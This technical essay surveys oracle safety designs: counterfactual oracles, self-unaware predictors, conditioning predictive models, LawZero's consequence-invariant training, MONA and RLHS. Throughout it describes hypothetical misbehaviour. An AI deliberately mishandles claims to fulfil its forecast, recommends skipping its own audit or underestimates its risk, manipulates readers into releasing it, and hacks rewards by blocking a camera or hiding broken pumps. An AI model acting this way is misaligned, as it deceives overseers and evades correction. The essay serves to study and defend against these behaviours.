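The argument does hold for a plan to follow whatever the system says next. Suppose each software update can introduce a new fault, and that p is 0.02 in half of the quarters and 0.30 in the other half. The system can tell which kind of quarter it is, but the manager can't. The expected results per quarter are:

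- Always audit: 12,600
- Never audit: (12,922 + 11,830) / 2 = 12,376
- Follow the system's advice, if it recommends an audit exactly when p is 0.30: (12,922 + 12,600) / 2 = 12,761
- Follow the system's advice, if it always recommends skipping the audit: 12,376

Following the system's advice is the best plan if the system will be honest and ties for the worst if it won't. Carrying out this plan includes delivering the system's next answer and obeying it, so the plan's execution value has to include the effects of that answer. To score the plan, the predictor must forecast the system's honesty, and the system's later answers will determine whether that forecast is correct. If the next answer is the report the system is now choosing, there is no separate output to hold fixed.

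The insurer can avoid this by asking for a rule it can apply itself, such as "audit after any update that changes more than a tenth of the code". This rule may be less accurate than the system's judgement, but its value doesn't depend on the system's later outputs.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that oracles scored on accuracy may make their own forecasts come true, as in the flood barrier case. The claims system could do this without influencing anyone. If it had forecast that it would handle 12,000 claims correctly, and it were scored only on that forecast's accuracy, it could handle 12,000 correctly and deliberately mishandle the rest.

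### A system with no model of itself

In 2019 Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle with no concept of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to predict data, such as the contents of the internet, and builds a model of the world in which the system itself has no special status. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it won't conclude that it is that project. An ordinary program then searches the model for something like the most probable scenario in which someone finds a cure for cancer within ten years, and prints the result. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it exists would not try to manipulate people or preserve itself.

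People could still ask such a system about itself in the third person. Byrnes imagined holding up "a giant mirror" and asking how scientists might improve this type of machine. An insurer could describe its claims system, supply the records and ask what an audit would change. In both cases, the system would be answering a question about itself, but nothing in its model would identify it as the system being described.

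This might remove a motive for steering, but it wouldn't prevent errors. Byrnes expected the system's model of itself to be imperfect, because a perfect one would require it to simulate itself. He also considered that the system might predict that the famous oracle in Mexico gives manipulative answers, and then print one as its forecast. He thought this extremely unlikely, but suggested asking only for cures found by people with no access to AI oracles. The insurer can't use that restriction, because its question is about an AI system.

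It is also unclear how to build such an oracle. A commenter on the post agreed that it would probably be safe but said that "we have no idea how to do this". Information about a system's own effects on the world often helps it predict the world, so training it to predict well may teach it about itself. Byrnes then withdrew one of his own examples, an idealised program that searches for the algorithm that best predicts its data, because that algorithm might have a concept of itself. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises a similar doubt about the research behind LawZero's design, and says that an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself is a philosophically difficult idea. Byrnes replaced his proposal in August 2019 with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction.

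Migliarini and colleagues accidentally found something like a self-unaware system. Some small models often did not interpret "your model" in the prompt as referring to themselves. They treated the decision as a comparison between two other systems, and their advice was close to that of a neutral evaluator. This suggests that the bias depends on a model identifying one of the systems in the question as itself. But these models avoided the bias by misinterpreting the prompt, so the finding does not offer a practical way to get good advice.

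Even a system with no self-model could come to favour itself if the company that uses it selects for this, as with the two versions of the diet software. Suppose one version of the claims software always estimates p at 0.04 and another at 0.15, though the true risk is the same for both. The insurer follows their advice, so it audits only the second version, which loses two weeks of work each quarter. If neither has a fault, the first handles 13,000 claims and the second 11,000. An insurer that chooses by claims handled will keep the version that underestimates its own risk. Another commenter on Byrnes's post made the related point that evolution is not aware of itself but still seems to work in ways that preserve it.

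### Asking a different system

An insurer could instead ask a different system whether to audit the first one. The second system's future doesn't depend on the answer, and it can examine the first one's records without predicting its own work. It doesn't need to be better at handling claims than the first. The results for neutral evaluators in Migliarini and colleagues are encouraging, since even the same model gave different advice when it had no position to defend.

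However, a different system may still be biased. In the test with real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although the researchers considered Claude's scores better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5.1 also preferred GPT-5.2 to models from other companies. Migliarini and colleagues couldn't tell whether these preferences came from what the models had learned about product families or from deliberate training. An insurer that gets both of its systems from one company may therefore not get neutral advice, and a competitor's system might have the opposite bias.

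The two systems may also share a fault. If they learned from the same data, the second may fail to flag the first one's spoilt claims because it would have made the same mistakes. Suppose the chance of a fault is 15%, and a reviewer with its own training would detect a fault 80% of the time, while one with shared training would detect it 20% of the time. If neither reviewer raises false alarms, a clean report from the independent reviewer lowers the chance of a fault to about 3%, low enough to justify skipping the quarter's audit. A clean report from the related reviewer lowers it only to about 12%, so the audit is still worthwhile.

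### Options without a ranking

The insurer could also ask for a list of options instead of a recommendation. Karnofsky's tool would already have shown its user other actions that scored well. Here the system could give 12,600 for the audit, 13,000 − 3,900p for skipping it, and the threshold of 0.103, but leave p blank. The manager would then see that the decision depends on p, which she could estimate from the history of similar systems. If the system filled in 0.04 itself, the list would amount to a recommendation, because skipping the audit would score 12,844 against 12,600 for doing it.

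Leaving p blank doesn't help if the list omits a good option. Suppose a one-week audit would find the fault three times out of four. It would yield 12,800 − 900p correct claims, which is 12,710 at p = 0.10, about 100 more than either of the other plans. A manager who sees only the other two may spend a long time deciding whether p is 0.10 or 0.11 and never think of the audit. She can reduce this risk by asking people or other systems to add options before she sees any numbers.

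She could also stop asking the system whether to audit it. A full audit every quarter would mean processing 400 fewer claims out of 13,000, or about 3%. If the insurer has many such systems, it can audit some of them at random, whatever they recommend. Like the random choices in a decision market, these audits would test forecasts that otherwise go unchecked. If the systems' average estimate of the chance that an audit would find a fault is 4%, and the random audits find faults in 20% of the systems audited, the insurer has good reason to stop relying on their estimates, even if it never learns whether they were mistaken or lying.

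## Asking about a world in which the answer is never read

Random audits test a system's forecast fairly because the forecast can't affect whether the auditors come. A designer can extend this to other questions by randomly deleting some answers before anyone reads them. A deleted answer can't influence events, so its accuracy depends only on how well it predicts them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a question-answering system around this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and called it a counterfactual oracle.

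The model's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gives whatever answer earns it the most reward. At least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it from confinement, which would earn it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle that fits this description would always give such an answer.

### Scoring only the erased answers

The procedure has five steps:

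1. Users ask about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. A random draw, which the oracle can't influence, decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, say 1%.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays a reward according to a proper scoring rule.

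Let F be the quantity, o the answer and S the scoring rule, and let I_E be 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

reward = I_E × S(F, o)

The expected reward is the chance of erasure times the expected score after an erasure. Answers that people read add nothing to it, whatever the readers do. After an erasure, F can't depend on the answer o, because nobody has seen it. The oracle therefore does best by reporting E[F | E], the value it expects F to have when nobody reads the answer.

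In the example of the town that needs volunteers for its sandbag barrier, the barrier had a 0.30 chance of success if the published forecast was below 0.5 and a 0.95 chance if it was higher. Suppose the chance is 0.70 when the town sees no forecast.

| Forecast | Expected squared error if published | Expected squared error if erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

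Scoring only the erased forecasts favours 0.70 instead of 0.95.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presents the procedure as a coin flip between two modes and diagrams each mode with arrows from causes to effects. In "read mode" the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to it. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Neither diagram contains a path from the answer through its readers to the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world and the unread world side by side and reaches the same result.

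Even when an answer is erased, the automatic scorer still reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the scorer, and a participant in the discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* asked how anyone could make a scorer secure against a superintelligence. An answer that is a single number leaves little room for an attack, but a long text that another AI model has to assess leaves much more.

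### What the erasures cost

With a 1% chance of erasure, 10,000 questions yield about 100 scored answers. If a perfectly calibrated oracle gives a probability of 80% each time, the event will typically happen in 72 to 88 of those 100 cases, so only a large error would stand out. Raising the chance of erasure to 10% yields about 1,000 scored answers, but one user in ten then gets no answer. Scoring can also be slow, since a question about the next ten years takes ten years to score.

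Armstrong and O'Rourke get more scores from each erasure by letting it cover many questions and adding up the scores. With fifty questions per erasure, 100 erasures would produce 5,000 scores instead of 100, although errors in forecasts of one company's sales, profits and share price tend to be correlated.

The method also depends on users not putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose two newspapers each publish a sandbag forecast from their own counterfactual oracle. When a draw erases the first forecast, the town usually still reads the second. If the second is 0.95, the barrier has a 0.95 chance of success, so the first oracle learns to forecast 0.95 as well. The second oracle then learns the same forecast when its own is erased and the town reads the first, which makes the forecasts self-fulfilling again. A single draw that erases both forecasts would prevent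 this, but the newspapers would have to agree to share it.

### Why an unread plan has no result

Plans are harder to score than forecasts. Suppose the river town's council asks for an evacuation plan and the draw erases it before anyone sees it. The council follows its engineer's advice as usual, and three people die. They would have died whatever plan the draw had erased, so the number of deaths doesn't show whether the plan was good.

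Armstrong and O'Rourke give a medical example of the problem. Asking whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. In a 2019 post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles of this kind, and several of the suggestions are ways to score something like a plan.

One entrant, Wei Dai, proposed asking "What would happen if the next action is X?" and doing X if the draw erases the answer. Since X is in the question, people can carry it out and the answer can be scored without anyone reading it. A planner could ask about every candidate plan and rank them by the forecasts, which would be close to ranking them by execution value. However, somebody has to carry out X after every erasure, even if X is a terrible plan. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased and the planner asks about 50 evacuation plans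 before a flood, the chance of at least one erasure, which would commit the town to that plan, is 39%. A much smaller chance of erasure would make this unlikely but would leave hardly any answers to score.

Armstrong suggested using independent trials. Suppose a funder wants to know which of many research teams to support. It commits to picking two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing their work. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others. The erased answer doesn't influence which teams get the money, so the trial is fair. But the trial tests the oracle's choice directly only if that team is one of the two. With 20 teams, this happens after one erasure in ten, so 10,000 questions yield about ten direct tests. With the million projects in Armstrong's example, a trial would almost never test the oracle's choice directly.

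Using trials already under way is cheaper. A hospital that assigns patients to treatments at random could score the oracle's erased recommendations against the trial results. This works for choosing between the diet and the pill, but not for a treatment the software has just invented.

### Predicting what people would have proposed

The council can score a plan by how closely it matches one that people write, rather than by its results. It asks the oracle what a team of engineers would propose after a year's work. If the draw erases the answer, the team does the work, and a program compares the team's plan with the oracle's. The draw erases 1% of answers on average, so 10,000 questions take about 100 team-years instead of 10,000, and the council gets a plan at once for the other 99%.

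Dai's entries used this approach. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts that would appear on a research forum, and in another, it predicts the action a committee would recommend. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (June 2020), Armstrong gave Dai the prize for counterfactual oracles and wrote that the best suggestions all used the oracle to tell people what they would have achieved by doing the work themselves.

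The method rewards the oracle for matching the team's plan, so the oracle has no incentive to find a better one. It also copies the team's faults. If the engineers would have exaggerated the danger to get their plan approved, an accurate prediction contains the same exaggeration, and the council reads it even though the oracle didn't choose it for its effect on them.

The measure of likeness can also lead to a bad plan. Suppose the team is equally likely to recommend a three-metre flood wall or no wall and a better siren. If answers are scored by the squared error in the wall's height, the answer with the lowest expected error is a 1.5-metre wall, which nobody would recommend and which a severe flood would overtop. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a score that avoids such averages. The oracle names one option and its probability, and its expected score is highest when it names the most likely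 option. If the chances are 0.5 for the wall, 0.3 for the siren and 0.2 for moving the houses, one such rule gives expected scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the wall.

Another entrant in the contest proposed a version that does include results. The users commit to writing, a week after any erasure, the message that would have been most useful to them at the start of that week, and the oracle predicts that message. A council could spend the week trying out a plan and then write down how it went. The entrant also warned that if a hostile AI appeared during an unread week, it could write the message, and the oracle would predict its text for the readers in the ordinary world. Longer chains of messages would increase the risk. Dai noted that the hostile AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain influence in another one. The entrant later suggested that users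 could prevent long chains by not using any oracle for a week after a one-week question is erased.

### Putting the supposition into the question

A designer can also ask the predictor to suppose an erasure instead of carrying out real ones. The question might be, "Suppose a printer fault destroys this report before anyone reads it, and the council's staff carry out plan p because the county has ordered it. How many people will die?" The staff can carry out the plan even though the report goes unread, because the plan reaches them from another source. No user loses an answer either, but nobody can check the forecast unless these events happen.

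*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle programmed to pick its answer by calculating what would happen in a modelled world where people always see a blank screen, although in the real world they always see the answer. No answers have to be erased, but the system then has no records of blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests using records of occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. Someone who has just read a forecast of the wheat harvest knows as little about tonight's flood as someone who has seen a blank screen. This seems reasonable for a new question, but less so when people have come to expect an answer every night.

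Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply a similar idea to language models. They propose giving a purely predictive model observations, such as the title of a research report and the date, and having it predict what people would write in a world without powerful AI. They mainly worry that the model will infer that an AI wrote the text. An exceptionally strong game of chess, for example, was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990 but of a computer by 2022.

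Suppose a model estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that human researchers will solve some famous problem within a year. It also estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists and could arrange for a solution to appear. If the user supplies the title page of a solution, the hostile AI is about ten times as likely as a human to be the author. The model would then output its best guess at a text written to manipulate people, even though the model has no goal.

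This is again a conditional forecast, because the model treats the title page as evidence about what led to it. Users can lower the risk of getting a hostile AI's text by asking for something less ambitious, such as a competent evacuation plan, which human engineers often write. They can also add observations that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. But if a hostile AI could fake an observation about the future, that observation can't reduce the probability the model gives to a hostile author below the probability it gives to such an AI existing today. Splitting the work into many small requests has limited benefit because the risk accumulates. If each request has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a hostile AI's text, a user should expect about one such text in 1,000 requests.

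### Suppositions that contradict the data

A predictor may have evidence that a supposition is false. Suppose its records include the minutes of a meeting at which the council discussed last month's report, and a user asks it to suppose that nobody read that report. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(deaths | unread) = P(deaths and unread) / P(unread)

If the minutes lead the predictor to assign zero probability to the report being unread, both numbers on the right are zero and the ratio is undefined. Any answer then fits the data equally well, so training can't favour the right one. Even if P(unread) is one in a million, an error of one in a million in the numerator can move the answer from 0 to 1, and such a small error would hardly show up in training. A system that had somehow acquired a goal could exploit this by giving whatever answer served that goal.

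A language model may also predict as if the contradiction had another explanation. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model trained on data up to 2022 and then given a report of a nuclear war in 2020. It may predict as if the past had been different, but it may also predict as if the report were fiction or a deceptive AI had manipulated the records.

The council can avoid most of this by supposing a future event, such as a printer fault at six this evening, because no record contradicts it. Treating the fault as an intervention also helps, because the predictor then doesn't have to divide by the probability of a fault. But this requires a good model of causes, which the predictor may not be able to learn from text alone.

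### Forecasts for the wrong world

The most obvious objection to the method is that people will read the answer, and a forecast that assumes nobody reads it can then be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecasts. If people saw them, each company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of its forecast. A company that would have earned 6, and was forecast to earn 6, therefore earned 7.8.

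The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. According to the formula, a network that predicts the unread world perfectly will publish forecasts that are too low for every profitable company, because each earns 30% more than its forecast. For the company in the example, the self-consistent forecast is 10.5.

The objection matters less if users only need a ranking. All the profits rise by the same 30%, so the company with the highest forecast still earns the most. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Many planning questions have this property, since recommending the diet doesn't change what it does for a patient who follows it. Route planning is an exception when every driver gets the same recommendation.

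The error can be welcome when the forecast is a warning. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once they act on them. If the oracle forecasts ten deaths in a world where no one reads its answer, and the council reads it and orders an evacuation, the council will be glad that the forecast did not come true.

Users could also correct for the effect. After a few years, an investor might notice that companies earn 30% more than their published forecasts and adjust for it. This correction is harmless as long as the developers don't use the published results to retrain the oracle or to choose between versions of it. If they do, the oracle is again scored on answers that people have read, which restores its incentive to influence readers.

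A harder problem is that a world in which no one reads the answer becomes less like the real one as people come to rely on the system. If a hospital consults the software about every patient, a missing answer is an emergency, and the staff may call in a specialist. The erased forecasts then describe patients whom a specialist has treated. Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers, because it is about a world "that we don't inhabit".

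Bengio and colleagues credit a related idea, the "counterfactual disconnection" of Babcock and others, as an inspiration, but their predictor forecasts the effects of its released answers instead of assuming there are none. The forecasts therefore apply to a world where people read them, but this also means having to choose between self-consistent forecasts.

### Questions about the system's own future

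Assuming that nobody uses the system's outputs works worst when the plan is about the system itself. Suppose the insurer asks its claims system whether to audit it, and the prediction is for a world where nobody uses any of the system's outputs for the next 13 weeks. In that world, the system's predecessor handles all 10,400 claims (800 a week), whether or not the insurer audits the system and whether or not the system has a hidden fault. The predicted results are the same with and without the audit, because the system does none of the work that the audit was meant to protect.

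The predictor could instead assume that only today's answer goes unread. This preserves the comparison between auditing and not auditing. But next week's answer may also influence the manager, and the assumption no longer rules that out.

In the discussion *Oracle paper*, one participant proposed that a counterfactual oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers, so that nobody would have to stop users from asking again. The reply was that this world is extremely improbable and its users would probably be frustrated and behave oddly, yet it would determine every answer. With one answer a week and a 1% chance of erasure, the chance that all 13 answers in a quarter are erased is 1 in 10²⁶. No insurer will ever observe such a quarter, so no score could correct the oracle's forecasts about it.

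To answer whether people should follow its advice next year, the system has to forecast that advice. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a model believes it is predicting its own output, any output counts as a correct prediction. Supposing a past without the system may not help because, they note, a predictor that takes its own existence as evidence might fill in any alternative past so that it still leads to the predictor's creation.

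The method works better for a fact that is already settled, such as whether the claims system has a fault today. The insurer can ask for the probability that an audit would find a fault, and have the same random draw that erases the answer also trigger the audit. A low probability then can't prevent the audit in any case that counts towards the score.

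## Training a planner without feedback from its plans' results

In their design for LawZero, Bengio and colleagues train the predictor only on records that already exist, so the later effects of its answers cannot influence that training. They call this consequence-invariant training. It goes further than the counterfactual oracle approach, in which designers still score the oracle on events that follow its answers, although they count only the answers nobody read.

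### A fixed set of records

Before training, a program rewrites each record so that it states either a fact, such as a measured river level, or an act of communication, such as "The mayor said in March that the flood wall is sound." The record about the mayor is true even if the wall has cracks. The predictor has to explain why the mayor said this, and its possible explanations must always include that the wall is sound. A consultant's slanted report therefore serves as evidence about the consultant rather than as text for the predictor to imitate.

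Training has a single target, the probabilities obtained by updating a prior on all the records by Bayes' rule. The prior assigns an initial probability to every causal explanation under consideration. The loss J, which training is meant to reduce, is zero for a predictor that gives exactly the target probabilities and positive for any other. The target depends on the prior and the records, and nothing the predictor later causes can change it.

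The main rule, Requirement 3.36 in the paper, covers the loss, the procedure that updates the predictor, and the choice of which saved copy to keep. None of these may favour or penalise a predictor because of what its released answers cause, whether the consequences are real, merely predicted, or just what somebody wants. In the sandbag example, where a high published forecast brought out the volunteers, the rule would forbid developers to:

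- keep the copy whose published forecasts turned out to have the smallest errors (real consequences)
- simulate the volunteers and reward the copy whose forecasts would bring most of them out (predicted consequences)
- give extra credit for any forecast above 0.5 because the town wants a barrier (desired consequences)

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his own team, Brazil, will lose at the World Cup and then throws the match. Consequence-invariant training removes the predictor's reward for influencing events, although the predictor can still influence them.

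Developers may still learn from what happens. If the town publishes a forecast of 0.95 and the barrier holds, they can add both facts to a larger dataset for a later training run. They would then train the next predictor to explain these facts in the same way as a barrier that held in another country.

The predictor's answers can therefore still shape the data for its successors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current run doesn't reward this influence and that the predictor keeps no memory between questions. This removes an incentive, but the feedback remains. For example, a predictor that happened to publish 0.95 before every flood would leave records in which volunteers always came.

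The rule also has to apply to people who don't work on the training code, such as managers who choose between finished versions based on how many customers renew their contracts.

### Forecasting effects without being rewarded for them

A planner needs forecasts of what plans and answers would cause, so its predictor has to learn about consequences. Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on questions that suppose a particular answer is released, and suggest including toy cases where publishing a forecast changes the outcome. But no training signal may flow back through the released answer to the predictor.

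Neural networks learn by tracing an error back to the internal numbers that produced it and adjusting them. Suppose the predictor has learned from the records that 30% of volunteers read forecasts, and on this basis predicts that publishing 0.95 would bring out 200 people. A training step on that prediction could normally change the 30% as well. Bengio and colleagues suggest blocking this path by splitting the loss into two parts:

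J = J_past(beliefs about the past) + J_future(forecasts, with beliefs about the past held fixed)

The records alone then determine the predictor's beliefs about the past, and its forecasts must follow from those beliefs. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this split is enough to satisfy their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

They also assume that every causal mechanism at work in the future has operated somewhere in the past. People reacted to weather services and newspapers long before this predictor existed, so it can learn from those cases how people might react to its own answers. The assumption is weakest for the most capable systems, because there may be no records of how a council behaves when it trusts a machine more than any engineer.

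### Futures that can trade places

Forbidden signals can be hard to recognise in computer code, so Bengio and colleagues also define them mathematically. The definition starts from all possible histories of the world, each with its prior probability. A reshuffle, written σ, rearranges the histories without changing the past or the prior probability of any set of histories. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, σ could swap each history in which it lands heads with a matching one in which it lands tails.

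Let σy be the statement that y becomes after the reshuffle, so that "heads" becomes "tails". A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every reshuffle and every pair of questions it can answer:

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

Training is consequence-invariant if, for any predictors A and B, a training step is as likely to turn A into B as it is to turn σA, the reshuffled version of A, into σB, the reshuffled version of B.

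Suppose two predictors are equally accurate mirror images of each other. Releasing the first one's answers tends to bring about event E, while releasing the second one's tends to bring about an equally probable event F. If the developers give the first predictor a better score because they prefer E, they violate the definition, since an invariant loss must give both predictors the same score.

The Bayesian target satisfies the definition because it depends only on the past and the prior, and reshuffling changes neither. A predictor that always answers 0.5 also satisfies it, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. A predictor partway through training will almost certainly violate it, because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the requirement on the training process, not on every predictor it passes through.

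### A random walk that forecasts can push

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, kept between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor could influence the counter's direction while staying calibrated.

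Now reshuffle the future by swapping left and right everywhere and replacing each published forecast q with 1 − q. The prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely, so it can't tell the two versions of the future apart. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy:

Q(right | counter at z) = 1 − Q(right | counter at −z)

The forecasts for any two mirror-image positions must add up to 1, and the forecast at 0 must be 0.5. The table gives the published chance of a step to the right under three steering rules.

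| Position | Steer towards +3 | Steer towards 0 | Push away from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The definition excludes steering towards +3, because the forecasts at −2 and +2 add up to 1.5. It allows steering towards 0, because that rule is its own mirror image. This steering can be strong enough to keep the counter within one step of 0 about 78% of the time in the long run, whereas a counter that moves at random is on average about 8 steps away after 100 turns. The equation also allows a predictor to push the counter away from 0 in whichever direction the counter first moves.

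Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition gives no protection when the target is the point of symmetry. They also describe a version without such a point, in which the counter moves around a ring and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position. Every position is then equivalent under the prior, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards a particular one.

Most real decisions have no obvious mirror image. An audit of the insurer's claims system could be swapped with no audit only if both were equally probable given the past and everything that followed could be relabelled to match. The symmetry's protection depends on how many such swaps exist and whether the predictor's questions can express them, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. For the audit, the ban on consequence-based signals probably gives more protection than the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues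 argue that a typical violation of the ban also violates the symmetry, but they leave the exact relation to future work.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Training never quite reaches its target, so Bengio and colleagues also try to limit the chance that an imperfect predictor is dangerous. The developers first name a harmful event. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, apart from those that LawZero's guardrail withholds as too risky, would increase the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with releasing nothing. The result is a short inequality:

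chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, among all the predictors that random initialisation could produce. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors at any given level of loss. If at most 1 in a billion predictors is dangerous at any level of loss, and training can increase the share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in a million.

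The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the result is only as strong as the case that C_bad and R_shell are both small, and nobody can calculate either number directly. The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio presented an earlier version of this idea in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, arguing that predictors with goals of their own fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

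Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each user, or 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors would make all of them.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example may make the danger look less likely than it is, because a network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that treated flattery as harmless could misjudge most of those turns at once. If 1% of predictors had this fault, the share of dangerous ones could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues concede that their argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary greatly with little effect on its loss.

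Researchers could show that R_shell is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would be little evidence that R_shell is small. Random sampling is also an impractical way to find the well-trained predictors that matter most, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss.

The bound also does not show that the ideal predictor is safe. Bengio and colleagues must separately assume that a perfectly trained predictor with a guardrail would not cause too much harm over its whole period of use. Many releases that each seem acceptable could together cause harm.

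### Limits of the method and criticism from outside

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance is difficult to verify from a system's answers alone. An inspector would have to find a suitable reshuffle and compare the answers to both versions of a question. The guarantee is also relative to the prior. If somebody designs the prior or selects the records so that an honest predictor leads people towards a harmful decision, training will reproduce that bias. The analysis covers only a single predictor, not several that interact or agents that developers build on top of one. The argument is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues have yet to test its main assumptions on a trained predictor.

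*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a criticism of an earlier version of the design, points out that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with steps that include building an AI agent to do it. Consequence-invariant training wouldn't prevent this answer, because building the agent might be the plan most likely to cure cancer, and the predictor could give this answer without trying to influence anybody. LawZero grants that its predictor would not be motivated by moral principles, although it could predict whether an act violates them.

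The other main objection in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is that a system can't discover causes by observation alone. It has to act and see what happens, or start with causal assumptions. A commenter replied that such assumptions are easy to obtain, since causes generally precede effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The poster answered that a system relying on what people have written about causes would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

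This objection is weaker against the 2026 design, because its records can include the results of experiments people have run, and a surrounding program can request new measurements. But the predictor can't learn by trial and error what its own recommendations do, so it may be less accurate than a system that can.

Even if the training works as intended, it determines only how the predictor learns. A planner that uses the predictor to search for the highest delivery value will still choose the false warning about the diet.

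### Rewarding a step for its expected usefulness

Two methods published in 2025 are for training systems that act or advise. Both modify reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. *MONA* (2025) presents the first, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. This method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes one step to set up a later one that earns reward in a way its designers didn't want.

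Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that come after it. Under MONA, a step earns only

r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The system still learns to take steps that pay off later, but only when the overseer expects them to.

Suppose an AI adviser helps the river town maintain its pumps for two weeks. The council rewards it in the second week according to how many pumps are reported as working. In the first week, the adviser can recommend inspecting the pumps or sending all the readings to itself, which would let it leave broken pumps out of the second week's report.

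| Step in the first week | Reward in week 1 | Reward in week 2 | Engineer's estimate of later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the pumps | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Send all readings to the adviser | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the inspection totals 7 and redirecting the readings totals 10, so training favours redirecting them. Under MONA, the inspection scores 2 + 4 = 6 and redirecting the readings scores 0 + 1 = 1, so training favours the inspection. This works even if the engineer doesn't notice the trick, as long as she sees little benefit in redirecting the readings.

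If she had mistakenly put that benefit at 7, MONA would also have favoured the trick. *MONA* accepts losing some protection against errors within a single step in order to remove hacks spread over several steps, because single-step hacks are easier to address.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains why both parts of the method are necessary. A short-sighted system can still hack its reward if the hack is rewarded immediately, and a far-sighted system that seeks approval can take many steps to influence the person who gives it.

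Camera Dropbox is a small simulated world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can earn extra reward by blocking the camera first. In *MONA*, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, while those trained with the paper's new method did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reproduced the public version of the experiment and found the same difference.

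It also added methods for learning the approval signal. This matters because the designers of a tiny world can calculate how useful each step is, whereas an overseer in a real town has to estimate it and will sometimes be wrong. A successful reproduction in the same small world doesn't show that MONA would work with a fallible human overseer.

Training a planner with MONA is close to training it on execution value. If the engineer estimates what would follow from carrying out a recommended step, the score doesn't depend on whether the council later adopts it. But she has to read the recommendation, so wording that makes her overestimate its benefits will raise the score. And if the immediate reward, r^I, included the councillors' ratings of the report, the planner would learn to please them.

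### Rating advice after its consequences

The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, comes from *RLHS* (2025). In ordinary training on human feedback, people often rate advice as soon as they read it, before they know whether it was any good. In RLHS, people first see a simulation of what the advice leads to and then rate the advice.

*RLHS* tested this in simulations of three advisory tasks and with human participants. Compared with training on immediate feedback, the method significantly improved how well people's choices served them, while satisfaction remained high. The improvement also appeared to carry over from one task to another.

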